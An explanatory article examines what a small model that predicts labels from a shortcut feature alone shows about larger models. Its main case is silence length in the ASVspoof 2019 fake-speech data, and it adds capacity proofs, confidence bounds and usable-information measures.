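# What a small model's success on shortcut features shows about larger models

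## What does the argument claim?

When machine-learning researchers suspect that a dataset's labels can be predicted from a detail that has little to do with the task, they often train a very small model on that detail alone and see how well it does. For example, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, trained a small neural network to separate recordings of real people from fake speech using only the length in seconds of the silence at the start of each recording. On recordings outside its training set, the network reached an equal error rate of 15.12%, where random guessing gives 50%.

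The equal error rate (EER) is the usual measure of a detector's performance in this field. A detector gives each recording a score, and its user picks a threshold above which a recording counts as fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real recordings by mistake. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the detector wrongly flags the same percentage of real recordings as it misses of fakes, so lower is better. At 15.12%, the network wrongly flags about 15 of every 100 real recordings and misses about 15 of every 100 fakes.

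The clue comes from how people made the dataset. The recordings belong to ASVspoof 2019, a public collection built for a competition in detecting fake speech. Its real recordings tend to begin and end with longer silences than its synthetic ones. Text-to-speech systems usually produce no silence there because their developers tend to trim it from the training audio. But a pause before the first word does not make a voice genuine, and a forger could add one in seconds.

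Larger detectors that receive the sound itself do better on the same data, with EERs of roughly 4% to 7%. The small network's result makes it less certain what those figures measure. If a tiny network can get most of the answers right from one number, a larger network trained on similar data could be getting many of its answers the same way. Researchers also make this inference about text and images, and it is easy to conclude more from it than it supports.

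### Terms

A *feed-forward network* passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers, without loops. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The silence network had two hidden layers of 128 units and a single output, with about 17,000 adjustable weights in total. An algorithm adjusts these weights to reduce the error on the *training data*, which are labelled examples. Researchers then measure the network's performance on *test data*, which are examples kept out of training.

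A *shortcut feature*, or cue, is a property of the input that predicts the label in a dataset but not in the task the dataset is meant to represent. A *core feature* is relevant to the label in the intended task and remains relevant outside the dataset. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these "cheat" and "true" features. The field has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three competing definitions: a feature that works until the data change, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. Silence length is a shortcut under either of the first two definitions.

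*Capacity* is the range of functions that a family of models can represent, whether or not training finds them. *Pretraining* is earlier training on a different, usually much larger dataset. WavLM Base, a speech model with about 94 million weights, was pretrained on 960 hours of recorded speech before anyone used it to detect fake speech. After pretraining, researchers typically either train the whole model further on the new task or freeze it and train a small classifier on its outputs. Elabid and Arar (2026) took the second approach with WavLM Base in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* and found that trimming the silence from the test audio made the classifiers on all 12 layers perform worse.

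The silence network is a *cue-only model*, a small model whose only input is the suspected shortcut. A *full-input model* receives the whole input, including both shortcut and core features. A *partial-input baseline* falls between the two. It is a model of any size trained without some necessary part of the input, for example with a question about a picture but not the picture itself.

### Where the idea of a shortcut comes from

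Much of this vocabulary comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which grouped a scattered set of failures under one name. Psychologists already knew the phenomenon as unintended cue learning. The paper describes rats that seemed to tell apart the colours in a maze, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. Machine learning researchers had their own terms, including "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect", the second named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was actually watching its questioner.

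Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy example. They trained a three-layer feed-forward network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing when the shapes were moved elsewhere, because it had learned positions and ignored shapes. At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). These rules can be distinguished only by a test that breaks one of the regularities in the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that passes tests on data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data from a different one.

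Real cases are similar. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that staff placed in the picture, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others.

Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts both to opportunities in the data and to the way a model combines features into a decision. A cue-only model is an excellent test for such opportunities. The argument from small models to large ones is an attempt to infer from that test how a larger model combines features.

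### The premises

Few authors write the argument out in full. Spelled out, it has four premises.

1. The cue-only model succeeds: from the cue alone, it predicts the labels of test data well above chance.
2. The larger model receives the cue: its input contains the cue, or enough to work it out.
3. The larger model can represent the same rule: some setting of its weights extracts the cue and maps it to the label as the small model does.
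4. The larger model trains on similar data: the cue is present there and points to the same labels.

Only the first premise is an experimental result. The others are assumptions about the larger model that usually go unstated because they look obvious, but they can be false. Premise 2 is doubtful for a detector that receives a random slice from the middle of each recording, because it has no reliable access to the silence at the start. Premise 3 can fail when the larger model has a more sophisticated design that can't use a shortcut available to a cruder one. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, could not have used the position shortcut with the stars and moons.

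Premise 4 depends on what counts as "similar", and two parts of ASVspoof 2019 show that datasets that seem similar can have opposite shortcuts. One part contains synthetic and converted speech, and its real recordings have longer silences than the fakes. Another part contains replay attacks, in which someone plays a recording of the true speaker back to the system. Chettri, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification*, found that the fakes in this part tend to end with more silence than the real recordings. A rule that equates long silence with real speech would help on the first part and hurt on the second, though both come from the same year's competition.

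### Three conclusions

From these premises people draw conclusions of quite different strength.

The *capacity claim* is that some setting of the larger model's weights would exploit the cue. It depends on premises 1, 2 and 3, but not on any assumption about training.

The *learning claim* is that ordinary training on similar data would reach such a setting. It depends on all four premises and an unlisted fifth, that training tends to settle on the cue even when core features are available to learn.

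The *use claim* is that the outputs of one particular trained model depend on the cue. Inferring this from the small model alone requires everything the learning claim requires, plus the assumption that training went the usual way for the model in question. An experiment on that model can replace this whole chain of inference.

Suppose an engineer trains two copies of the same large detector, one on the original ASVspoof recordings and the other on the same recordings with the silence trimmed from both ends. The capacity claim is true of both copies or of neither, because they have the same architecture and the same kind of input. The use claim may well be true of the first copy, but the second copy's training data lacked the cue, so nothing in it rewarded treating silence length as a sign of real speech. Facts about capacity therefore can't distinguish the two copies, and neither can the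 score of a cue-only model trained on the original data, since that score doesn't depend on either copy.

### How researchers put it

The verbs usually indicate which claim an author is making. Chettri and colleagues noticed that one of their networks did much better on the last four seconds of the replay recordings than on the first four. They inspected the recordings that it classified most confidently, saw the extra silence, and hypothesized that "any model (deep or shallow)" trained on those data "could exploit the duration of silence as a discriminative cue". The word "could" marks this as the capacity claim, and they state it carefully, with an explicit exception for models that discard the information, which is premise 2. They then tested the use claim directly by removing the silence. They did not train a cue-only model.

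Müller and colleagues make two of the claims within a few pages. "Any data-driven learner", they write in the introduction, "will pick up on this uneven distribution of silences", which is the learning claim, stated without a hedge. They make a use claim more cautiously when they discuss the stronger detectors, writing "we suspect that these deep learning models use the duration" of the silence. They too ran further experiments to support this claim.

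One variant doesn't require anyone to know the cue in advance. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, give the small model the whole input and rely on its low capacity to confine it to simple rules. When it does about as well as a high-capacity network (HCN), they treat this as "a warning signal that the HCN may have succumbed to a shortcut". In their demonstration, a model with no hidden layers and a 56-layer network both learned to classify handwritten digits whose colour gave away the answer, and their accuracies differed by only 2.9 percentage points. On ordinary digits without the colour cue, the large network's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 38.4%. The warning was right in that case, but the method assumes that a simple solution to a hard problem is probably a false one, which can mislead when the task is actually easy. Dagaev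 and colleagues call this assumption a prior and concede that nobody can know for certain what is a shortcut and what isn't.

The most exact wording of the argument comes from work on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025, revised 2026), Brown, Yang and colleagues train a language model on a visual benchmark's questions without the images or videos. Because the model has seven billion weights, it counts as a partial-input baseline rather than a small, cue-only model. They describe its score on held-out questions as a "lower bound on what a stronger diagnostic could exploit with the same access". "Could" limits the claim to what such a diagnostic is able to do, and "the same access" is premise 2. The "stronger diagnostic" is another model built to audit the benchmark, not a model taking the test. As Brown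 and colleagues write, "The probe audits the data, not a model". The stronger diagnostic may therefore learn from the correct answers to other test questions, as the first model did.

Looser versions of the argument are easy to find. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) compares three types of image classifier on pictures with artificial shortcuts added. It ends with a plan to study bigger models on the grounds that "larger models have more room to exploit shortcuts". This is plausible as a remark about capacity, but a larger model also has more room for the core features, and the remark gives no reason to expect that training will favor the shortcuts.

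### Why it matters

People treat a benchmark score as a measure of an ability, but a model without the ability can get the same score by using a cue. Chettri and colleagues warned that error rates on the replay recordings made detectors look better than they were, and that such a detector might be something of a "horse", an allusion to Clever Hans.

One widely used collection of true and fake news articles includes a field for each article's subject. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier given only this field labels the test articles with 100% accuracy, slightly better than the same kind of classifier does with the text. Premise 2 matters here too, because a model that receives only the articles cannot read the subject field. The perfect score does show that the true and fake articles came through different channels, and traces of those channels may survive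 in the text.

The same worry applies to the best models that answer questions about images. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on visual benchmarks with and without the images. On every benchmark, each model's accuracy without images was more than half its accuracy with them. Some of that accuracy comes from general knowledge and some from benchmarks with lopsided answers. For example, VSI-Bench includes questions about the layout of rooms in videos. Brown and colleagues found that the correct answer to over half of its counting questions is "2", so a model that always answers "2" gets most of them right without the video.

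## Did the argument hold for silence in fake-speech detection?

Silence in ASVspoof 2019 is the best-documented test of the argument, because researchers examined both the small model and many larger ones. The larger detectors got worse when researchers removed the silence, but by widely varying amounts. Some of the decline had little to do with the length of the silence, which was the small model's only input.

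### What the small network's score measures

The 15.12% EER that Müller and colleagues reported for their small network comes from the collection's evaluation set. On the development set, the network's EER was 31.09%. The two sets contain fakes from different speech-generating systems, which the field calls attacks and numbers A01 to A19. The training and development sets use A01 to A06, and the evaluation set uses A07 to A19.

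Most of the attacks are text-to-speech systems. The others are voice-conversion systems, which change the voice in a real recording but keep its silences. Müller and colleagues attribute the better evaluation score to attacks A07 to A16, which are all text-to-speech systems that can be detected by their short silences.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, confirmed this for each attack separately. Without training a model, they scored each recording by the proportion of it that is silent. In the evaluation set, the EER was below 8% for each of the ten text-to-speech attacks but 46% to 47%, close to guessing, for the three voice-conversion attacks. In the development set, results were close to guessing for three of the six attacks: both voice-conversion systems and one unusual text-to-speech system. The overall EERs were 18.2% on the evaluation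 set and 31.68% on the development set, similar to the small network's.

A rough calculation suggests that the mix of attacks explains nearly all of the gap. It assumes that a share *p* of the fakes have the same silences as real recordings, and that the rest have silences short enough to identify them perfectly. A threshold that wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the real recordings will also catch a fraction *f* of the fakes with realistic silences, so it misses *p*(1 − *f*) of all fakes. At the EER the two error rates are equal, so *f* = *p*(1 − *f*), or *f* = *p*/(1 + *p*). The EER would therefore be 33% on the development set, where half the fakes have realistic silences, and 19% on the evaluation set, where 3 in 13 do.

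The training set has the same attacks as the development set, so silence identified only about half of the attacks that the larger models trained on. Training therefore rewarded these models for finding other signs of fake speech too. The 15.12% figure overstates how useful silence was during training.

Müller and colleagues also report an accuracy of up to 85%, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Of the 71,237 recordings in the evaluation set, 63,882 are fake, so a program that calls every recording fake is right 89.7% of the time. The 85% appears to be 100 minus the EER. The EER itself isn't affected by the imbalance, because it measures errors on real and fake recordings separately.

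### Taking the silence away from larger detectors

Müller and colleagues then trained three larger networks on a representation of how each recording's sound energy is spread across frequencies over time. The networks were a residual network (ResNet), a convolutional network (CNN) with recurrent layers on top, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the sound in order. They trained each network on full recordings, on random 2.4-second crops, on recordings with the silence trimmed from both ends, and on crops of trimmed recordings.

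| Audio used in training and testing | ResNet | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recordings | 5.87% | 7.48% | 8.33% |
| Random 2.4-second crops | 24.68% | 20.02% | 19.05% |
| Silence trimmed | 27.23% | 26.27% | 27.28% |
| Trimmed, then cropped | 29.13% | 25.47% | 25.62% |

These are EERs on the evaluation set. None of the three networks did as well as the small network, whose only input was a single number, when the silence was trimmed or only sometimes included in the crop. Müller and colleagues read this as a strong hint that the networks draw "considerable, if not most of their discriminatory power" from the silence or its length.

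The development-set results complicate that reading. On that set, the CNN had an EER of 0.15% on full recordings and 0.68% on trimmed ones, far below the 31% that silence length alone could give. It had evidently learned other signs of the attacks it trained on and hardly needed the silence to recognise them. Those signs mostly failed on new attacks, while short silences still worked. So the jump from about 7% to about 26% mainly measures how much silence helped against unfamiliar attacks, not how much of the network's learning was about silence.

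Trimming silence from only the test audio leaves the trained network unchanged, so it answers a different question. When Müller and colleagues tested an LSTM trained on full recordings this way, its EER rose from 7.35% to 35.32%. This is direct evidence for the use claim about that LSTM, though some of the rise could come from testing it on audio unlike its training audio.

They also tried RawNet2, a larger network that takes the raw waveform and was an official baseline for the 2021 competition. Its EER was 3.61% when they trained it with the silence and 15.50% without it. Elabid and Arar point out that it is unclear from the description whether the test audio was trimmed too. RawNet2 did worse after training on trimmed audio, but the higher error could come from the change in training, a change in the test audio, or both.

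In a final experiment, Müller and colleagues gave the three larger networks the length of the silence as an extra input alongside the full audio, and performance did not improve. The researchers presume that the networks could already extract the length from the audio, which would support the assumption that a larger model has access to the cue. But this result is weak support at best, because a new input can do little to improve the fit of a network that already fits its training data almost perfectly, whether or not it was already using silence.

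The replay part of ASVspoof 2019, where the fakes have the longer silences, had provided similar evidence two years earlier. Chettri and colleagues removed the silence at the end of its recordings and tested three detectors. One was a CNN given the last four seconds of each recording. The other two were Gaussian mixture models, an older kind of classifier that scores each brief slice of sound separately and averages the scores.

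Removing the silence from the test audio alone raised the CNN's EER from 5.98% to 19.8%. The mixture models' EERs rose less, from 9.18% to 13.27% and from 10.06% to 15.59%. After retraining without the silence, the CNN had an EER of 12.85% on test audio without silence and 11.20% on the original test audio, while the mixture models' EERs ranged from 41% to 59%, around or worse than guessing. The CNN had relied most on the silence when it was available, but it was also the best at learning to use other cues, so a sharp drop after removing a cue doesn't mean that a model can't do the task another way.

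The competition's organisers ran the broadest test. Without telling competitors, they included in the 2021 test set some recordings from which software had removed everything but speech. According to their report, *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), the ten best systems for detecting synthetic and converted speech did substantially worse on these recordings, and the drop was larger for text-to-speech fakes than for voice conversion. This would be expected if the systems were using the length of silence, which voice conversion preserves. The systems were other teams' entries, and most combined several networks, so the problem wasn't limited to the networks that Müller and colleagues built.

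### Length or content?

Recorded silence contains microphone noise, breathing and the small sounds of a mouth opening, which a speech generator may reproduce badly or leave out. Trimming a silence removes these sounds and also changes its length, so a detector that gets worse after trimming may have been using either.

The difference between the length of a silence and its content matters for two reasons. First, the small network received only the length, so its success isn't evidence about content. Second, content may be a legitimate sign of fakery. Müller and colleagues argue that it is, because a text-to-speech system probably can't fake silence perfectly. *ASVspoof 2021* makes the same distinction, on the grounds that the length comes from how people built the database while the content belongs to natural recordings.

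The replay experiments largely avoid this problem. The silences that Chettri and colleagues removed were runs of zero-valued samples. They contained no breathing or background noise, so removing them discarded little information except their presence and length.

Zhang and colleagues tested how silence affects three detectors of synthetic and converted speech. SENet and LCNN are convolutional networks that work on spectral features, while AASIST works on the raw waveform. In one condition, they replaced every silence with zeros, which kept its length and position but destroyed its content. In another, they blanked out the speech and kept the silence, and in a third, they cut the silences out completely. The table gives equal error rates (EERs) on the evaluation set.

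| Audio used in training and testing | SENet | LCNN | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.14% | 6.76% | 1.59% |
| Silence blanked, length kept | 3.44% | 4.66% | 2.50% |
| Speech blanked, silence kept | 6.24% | 18.5% | 11.2% |
| Silence cut out | 20.1% | 26.4% | 21.0% |

Blanking the silences made SENet and AASIST slightly worse and LCNN better, but cutting them out made all three far worse. The models therefore appear to have relied mostly on the length of the silences. The comparison somewhat overstates the role of length, because Zhang and colleagues also cut the pauses within sentences, and the resulting joins may cause errors.

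The content of the silences still mattered, especially for voice conversion, where their length is useless. With the speech blanked out, AASIST had an EER of 0.15% on the development set, including 0.00% and 0.24% on the two voice-conversion attacks. The proportion of silence had given EERs of about 50% and 48% on the same attacks. So AASIST could identify familiar attacks almost perfectly from what was in their silences. Testing a small network that receives only a length in seconds cannot reveal this.

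Zhang and colleagues also tried adding silence to the fakes, which leaves the speech intact, instead of removing it. When they attached silences from real recordings to both ends of each fake, the EER of SENet, trained on unaltered audio, rose from 1.14% to 23.05%. It rose only to 2.90% with white noise and 2.65% with silences from other fakes, so the large increase depended on the silence sounding real, not just on the extra length. The kind of addition mattered less for AASIST, whose EER was 15.88% with real silence, 12.59% with white noise and 10.13% with silence from fakes, so length alone accounted for much of the effect. Both networks had trained on the same recordings and depended on silence, but they used it differently.

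### Four combinations of training and test audio

An experiment that trims only the test audio, or both the training and test audio, can't separate the value of silence as a cue from the general harm from trimming. Elabid and Arar dealt with this by running all four combinations of full and trimmed audio in training and testing, for their classifiers on each layer of frozen WavLM Base. They removed silence only from the two ends of the audio, leaving the pauses between words.

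Their results for layer 4 illustrate this well. The classifier used statistics pooling, which summarises each of the layer's 768 output values by its average and standard deviation over the recording. These are its EERs on the evaluation set, averaged over five training runs.

| | Tested on full audio | Tested on trimmed audio |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on full audio | 1.48% | 7.75% |
| Trained on trimmed audio | 5.37% | 5.99% |

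Trimming the test audio raised the error rate of the classifier trained on full audio by 6.27 percentage points, from 1.48% to 7.75%. It raised the error rate of the classifier trained on trimmed audio by only 0.62 points, from 5.37% to 5.99%. If trimming simply made fakes harder to detect, it should have hurt both classifiers about equally. Elabid and Arar call the difference between the two effects (−5.65 points) the interaction. It is the best single measure here of how much training on full audio made the classifier depend on silence.

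On full test audio, training without silence made results 3.89 points worse (5.37 against 1.48), because that classifier had never learned to use the silence. On trimmed test audio, training without silence made results 1.76 points better (5.99 against 7.75), because the classifier trained on full audio relied on the missing silence, while the other had learned more from the rest of the audio. Removing silence from both training and testing made results 4.51 points worse (5.99 against 1.48).

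The bottom row matters most for the original argument. A classifier that never trained on the silences at the ends still had an EER of about 6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Some silence did survive the trimming, and a classifier given only measurements of what was left had an EER of 33% to 36%. But stricter trimming raised the EER only modestly. On layer 5, with training and testing both on trimmed audio, it rose from 5.03% to 6.20% under the strictest setting, which may also have cut into quiet speech. These classifiers used the silence because it helped, but they could get most of what they needed from the rest of the recording.

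The classifier trained on full audio may instead have done badly on trimmed audio because trimmed audio was unfamiliar. Shim, Sahidullah and colleagues (2024) show in *Beyond Silence* how large this effect can be. They ran the same four combinations on AASIST-L, a smaller version of AASIST, but removed every silence longer than 50 milliseconds, including pauses between words. The version trained on trimmed audio had an EER of 18.65% on trimmed audio and 35.05% on normal audio. Restoring the silences nearly doubled its error rate, which is hard to explain as the loss of a useful cue. With Elabid and Arar's gentler trimming, the classifier trained on trimmed audio did slightly better when the silences were restored. Unfamiliarity therefore probably explains much less of their result, though their design can't rule it out.

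Classifiers using different layers relied on silence to different degrees, even though the cue was about equally available in each layer. Elabid and Arar could predict the length of the opening silence about equally well from every layer, accounting for roughly 74% of its variation. But trimming only the test audio raised the EER by between 6.3 points on layer 4 and 19.9 on layer 1, with slight differences between pooling methods. Broadly, the layers that did worst when trained and tested on trimmed audio also depended most on silence when it was present. Layer 1, for example, had an EER of 16% when both training and test audio were trimmed. A plausible explanation is that a classifier relies more on silence when it has less other useful information.

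Individual attacks differ in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that the proportion of silence alone separates attacks A10 and A13 from real speech almost perfectly, with EERs of 0.39% and 0.20%. A model that used only this cue would detect both about equally well. But Elabid and Arar's classifiers had plenty of other evidence for detecting A13 and little for A10. Removing silence from training and testing raised the EER on A10 by 17 to 24 points, depending on the layer and pooling method, but raised it on A13 by at most 0.12 points.

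A differently built detector had the same weakness. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) describes a system that combines several components, each designed to find one kind of flaw in the speech. The components gave only weak evidence against A10 until the researchers added one for the length of silences. That component gave very strong evidence, which the researchers treated as a warning sign of a shortcut.

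Elabid and Arar never altered WavLM, so their results don't show what happens when training changes the whole model. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Subspace Projection*, studied this in XLS-R and HuBERT, two pretrained speech models with about 300 million weights each. They calculated how much of the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes real from fake recordings lies within the pattern that distinguishes silence from speech. On the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set, the overlap was 13% to 14% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ASVspoof 2019 raised it to 28% to 30%, while fine-tuning on ASVspoof 5, a newer and more varied collection, raised it only to about 19%.

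This is some of the best evidence for the learning claim in large models, because it shows that training on this dataset strengthened the link with silence. But it is a measure of overlap and doesn't establish that silence caused any particular decision. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the overlap could come from another factor that accompanies silence.

### Recordings from other sources

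If a detector has learned that long silences mean real speech, it should make mistakes on real recordings that lack them. This can be checked with the deepfake part of the 2021 competition, which added real recordings from two other collections. The best system had an EER of 0.55% when the real recordings all came from ASVspoof 2019. Its EER was 23.39% when the fakes were the same but the real recordings came from a 2018 voice-conversion competition.

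The organisers then measured the proportion of each recording that contained no speech. That proportion alone distinguished the real recordings in ASVspoof 2019 from the real recordings in the 2018 collection with an equal error rate of 11.90%. *ASVspoof 2021* concludes that the competing systems had probably learned to recognise real speech partly by its silences. The collections also differ in speakers and recording conditions, so silence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

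Elabid and Arar tested their classifiers on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures gathered from public sources. Fakes in this collection tend to open with more silence than real recordings, the reverse of the pattern in the ASVspoof evaluation set. The median opening silence in ASVspoof is 0.77 seconds for real recordings and 0.05 for fakes. The In-the-Wild medians are 0.00 seconds for real recordings and 0.24 for fakes, perhaps because people cut the real clips out of longer broadcasts.

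They had also trained a cue-only model of their own, a logistic regression that received only the lengths of the opening and closing silences. Its EER on the ASVspoof evaluation set was 18.82% or 23.40%, depending on how quiet a sound had to be to count as silence. On In-the-Wild, the corresponding EERs were 49.20%, about the same as guessing, and 58.39%, somewhat worse.

The classifier on layer 4 of WavLM, trained on full ASVspoof recordings, had an EER of 18.26% on In-the-Wild. That is much worse than its 1.48% on ASVspoof, but a detector that judged mainly by the length of silence would have failed about as badly as the logistic regression did. Trimming silence from the In-the-Wild recordings lowered the EER only to 17.63%. The real clips had almost no silence to remove, so this result is weak evidence of how much the classifier still relied on silence.

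Removing silence from the training audio as well lowered the EER to 15.08%. With only 54 speakers of each kind in the collection, that improvement could be due to chance, but on layers 5 to 9 the equivalent improvement was large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. On those layers, silence had lowered the error rate within ASVspoof but raised it on recordings from elsewhere.

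## What does the small model's success prove?

The experiments on silence tested the large detectors directly. Without such experiments, a cue-only model's score supports only the capacity claim that some setting of the larger model's weights would do at least as well as the small model on data of the same kind. That claim has a short proof if the larger model receives the cue and can represent the small model's rule.

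### The proof

Let *x* be a full input, such as a recording, and *y* its label. Let *c*(*x*) be the cue, such as the length of the opening silence, and let *s* be the rule the small model learned for predicting a label from a cue. Extracting the cue and then applying *s* gives a rule for full inputs, *s*(*c*(*x*)). A rule's error is the probability that it mislabels a random example from the distribution that the test data were drawn from.

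Let *L* be the larger family, the set of functions the larger model can compute with some setting of its weights. The proof has three steps.

1. Assume that *L* contains the rule *s*(*c*(*x*)).
2. The lowest error in a set of rules can't be higher than the error of any one rule in the set.
3. Therefore the lowest error in *L* is no higher than the small model's error.

If *L* contains the chained version of every rule the small model could have learned, the same steps show that the best error in *L* is no higher than the best error in the whole small family. The same steps work for other measures of performance, including the equal error rate (EER). So if a family of detectors can measure the opening silence and then do what the silence network does, at least one detector in the family has an EER of at most 15.12% on the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set. All three of the larger networks that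 Müller and colleagues trained on full recordings did much better than this bound.

Only step 1 can fail, and it need not hold exactly. Suppose *L* contains a function that agrees with the chained rule on all but 2% of inputs. This function can be wrong only where the chained rule is wrong or where the two disagree. If the chained rule is wrong on 15% of inputs, the function is wrong on at most 17%.

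Standard methods can build a small network into a larger one of the same type. *Embedding Principle* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves that a wider network can reproduce the output of any narrower one. Its constructions add a neuron that has no effect or split an existing neuron in two. In one version of splitting, described in *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024), the copies have the same incoming weights and divide the original outgoing weight between them, so the next layer receives the same total.

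Making a network deeper requires an extra layer that passes its input on unchanged. This is easy with the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. *Net2Net* (2015) points out that this is impossible with the logistic sigmoid, an older alternative that maps every number into the range from 0 to 1. A deeper sigmoid network may still come close to the small network's rule, in which case the approximate version of the proof applies.

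These constructions address *s* but not *c*. The silence network takes a number of seconds as input, while a detector takes a waveform or a spectrogram and would have to compute that number from it.

### From a test score to a guarantee

The proof concerns the small model's true error, but researchers know only its error on a finite test set. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two can plausibly be. For a classifier fixed before the test and *n* independent test cases, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

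true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, derives this from a more general result. Let Δ be the true error minus the test error, and let λ be any positive number. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. The average of exp(λΔ) is at most exp(λ²/(8*n*)) by Hoeffding's lemma, so with probability at least 1 − δ, exp(λΔ) is at most exp(λ²/(8*n*))/δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that Δ is then at most λ/(8*n*) + ln(1/δ)/λ. This bound is smallest when λ is √(8*n* ln(1/δ)), which gives the formula.

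Suppose that half of all recordings are real and half are fake, and that the cue has two values, "long silence" and "short silence". Suppose also that the cue indicates the right label 85% of the time for both real and fake recordings, which is close to the silence network's performance at its EER threshold. The small model follows the cue and gets 850 of 1,000 test cases right.

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.00. Dividing by 2,000 gives 0.0015, and the square root is about 0.039. The small model's true accuracy is therefore above about 0.81, with 95% confidence. If the larger family contains the small model's rule, some setting of the larger model also has an accuracy above 0.81. The same bound applies to the best possible predictor of any kind, provided only that the full input determines the cue.

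Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound because it covers every possible error rate with one formula. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) describes Langford's exact method. This method finds the largest true error rate at which 150 or fewer mistakes in 1,000 cases would have a 5% chance. In the example, it raises the guaranteed accuracy to about 0.83.

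Both calculations fail if researchers used the test cases to choose the classifier. A model's error on its training data understates its error on new cases, and Gorriz includes a separate, more demanding bound for this situation. Trying many suspected cues and reporting the best one causes a milder version of the problem. Researchers who try 20 cues on the same 1,000 cases can allow for this by dividing δ by 20, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy from 0.81 to just under 0.80.

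A more serious difficulty is that test cases are often not independent. They come in groups, such as recordings by one speaker, and a model tends to get a whole group right or wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows that ignoring these groups can make margins of error misleadingly narrow. In the extreme case, where all the results in a group are identical, each group counts as a single observation. If the 1,000 recordings came from 100 speakers and each speaker's results were identical, the guaranteed accuracy would drop to 0.73.

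Gorriz proposes calling a feature discriminative only when its future error has an upper bound at a stated level of confidence. The cue in the example easily meets that standard, since its guaranteed accuracy of 73% is far above the 50% expected from guessing. With 17 right out of 20 independent cases, the test accuracy would still be 85%, but the guaranteed accuracy would be only 58%.

### Information that a model can use

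What a cue reveals about the label can be measured in bits as well as by accuracy. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so with balanced classes the label starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Once the cue is known, one label has a probability of 0.85 and the other 0.15. The remaining uncertainty is −0.85 log₂ 0.85 − 0.15 log₂ 0.15, or about 0.61 bits. A cue that is right 85% of the time therefore provides only about 0.39 of the 1 bit needed to determine the label.

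This calculation comes from Shannon's information theory, which doesn't account for the computation needed to extract information. An encrypted message therefore counts as containing all the information that unlimited computing power could recover from it, even if no practical model could recover any. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduces an alternative called *predictive V-information*, which counts only the information that a chosen family of models can use.

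In their definition, *V* is a family of functions that each take an input and return a probability for every label. The functions can also take a blank in place of the input. A function's penalty on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label, so confident mistakes are expensive. Three quantities follow:

- The *conditional V-entropy*, *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*), is the lowest average penalty that any function in *V* can achieve with the input.
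- The *V-entropy*, *H*ᵥ(*Y*), is the lowest average penalty that any function in *V* can achieve with the blank.
- The *V-information* from *X* to *Y* is *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*), the reduction in the penalty from seeing the input.

If *V* contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. In the worked example, V-information reaches the full 0.39 bits as long as *V* contains a function that assigns 50% to each label when the input is blank and 85% to the label the cue points to when there is a cue.

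Xu and colleagues prove that conditional V-entropy can't rise when the family grows. As before, this is because the lowest penalty in a larger set can't be higher than the lowest penalty in a set it contains. The result covers entropy but not information, because adding functions can also lower the penalty for a blank input. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) shows that if both families can represent the overall frequencies of the labels, the task is at least as easy for the larger one. Almost any neural network meets this condition.

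### When someone measures the cue first

In Shannon's theory, processing an input can never increase the information it carries about the label, but processing can increase V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of a text encrypted with RSA. The encrypted text determines the original, so the two carry the same Shannon information about any label. But a family of language models could predict the label far better from the original, so decrypting the text first increases the information that the family can use.

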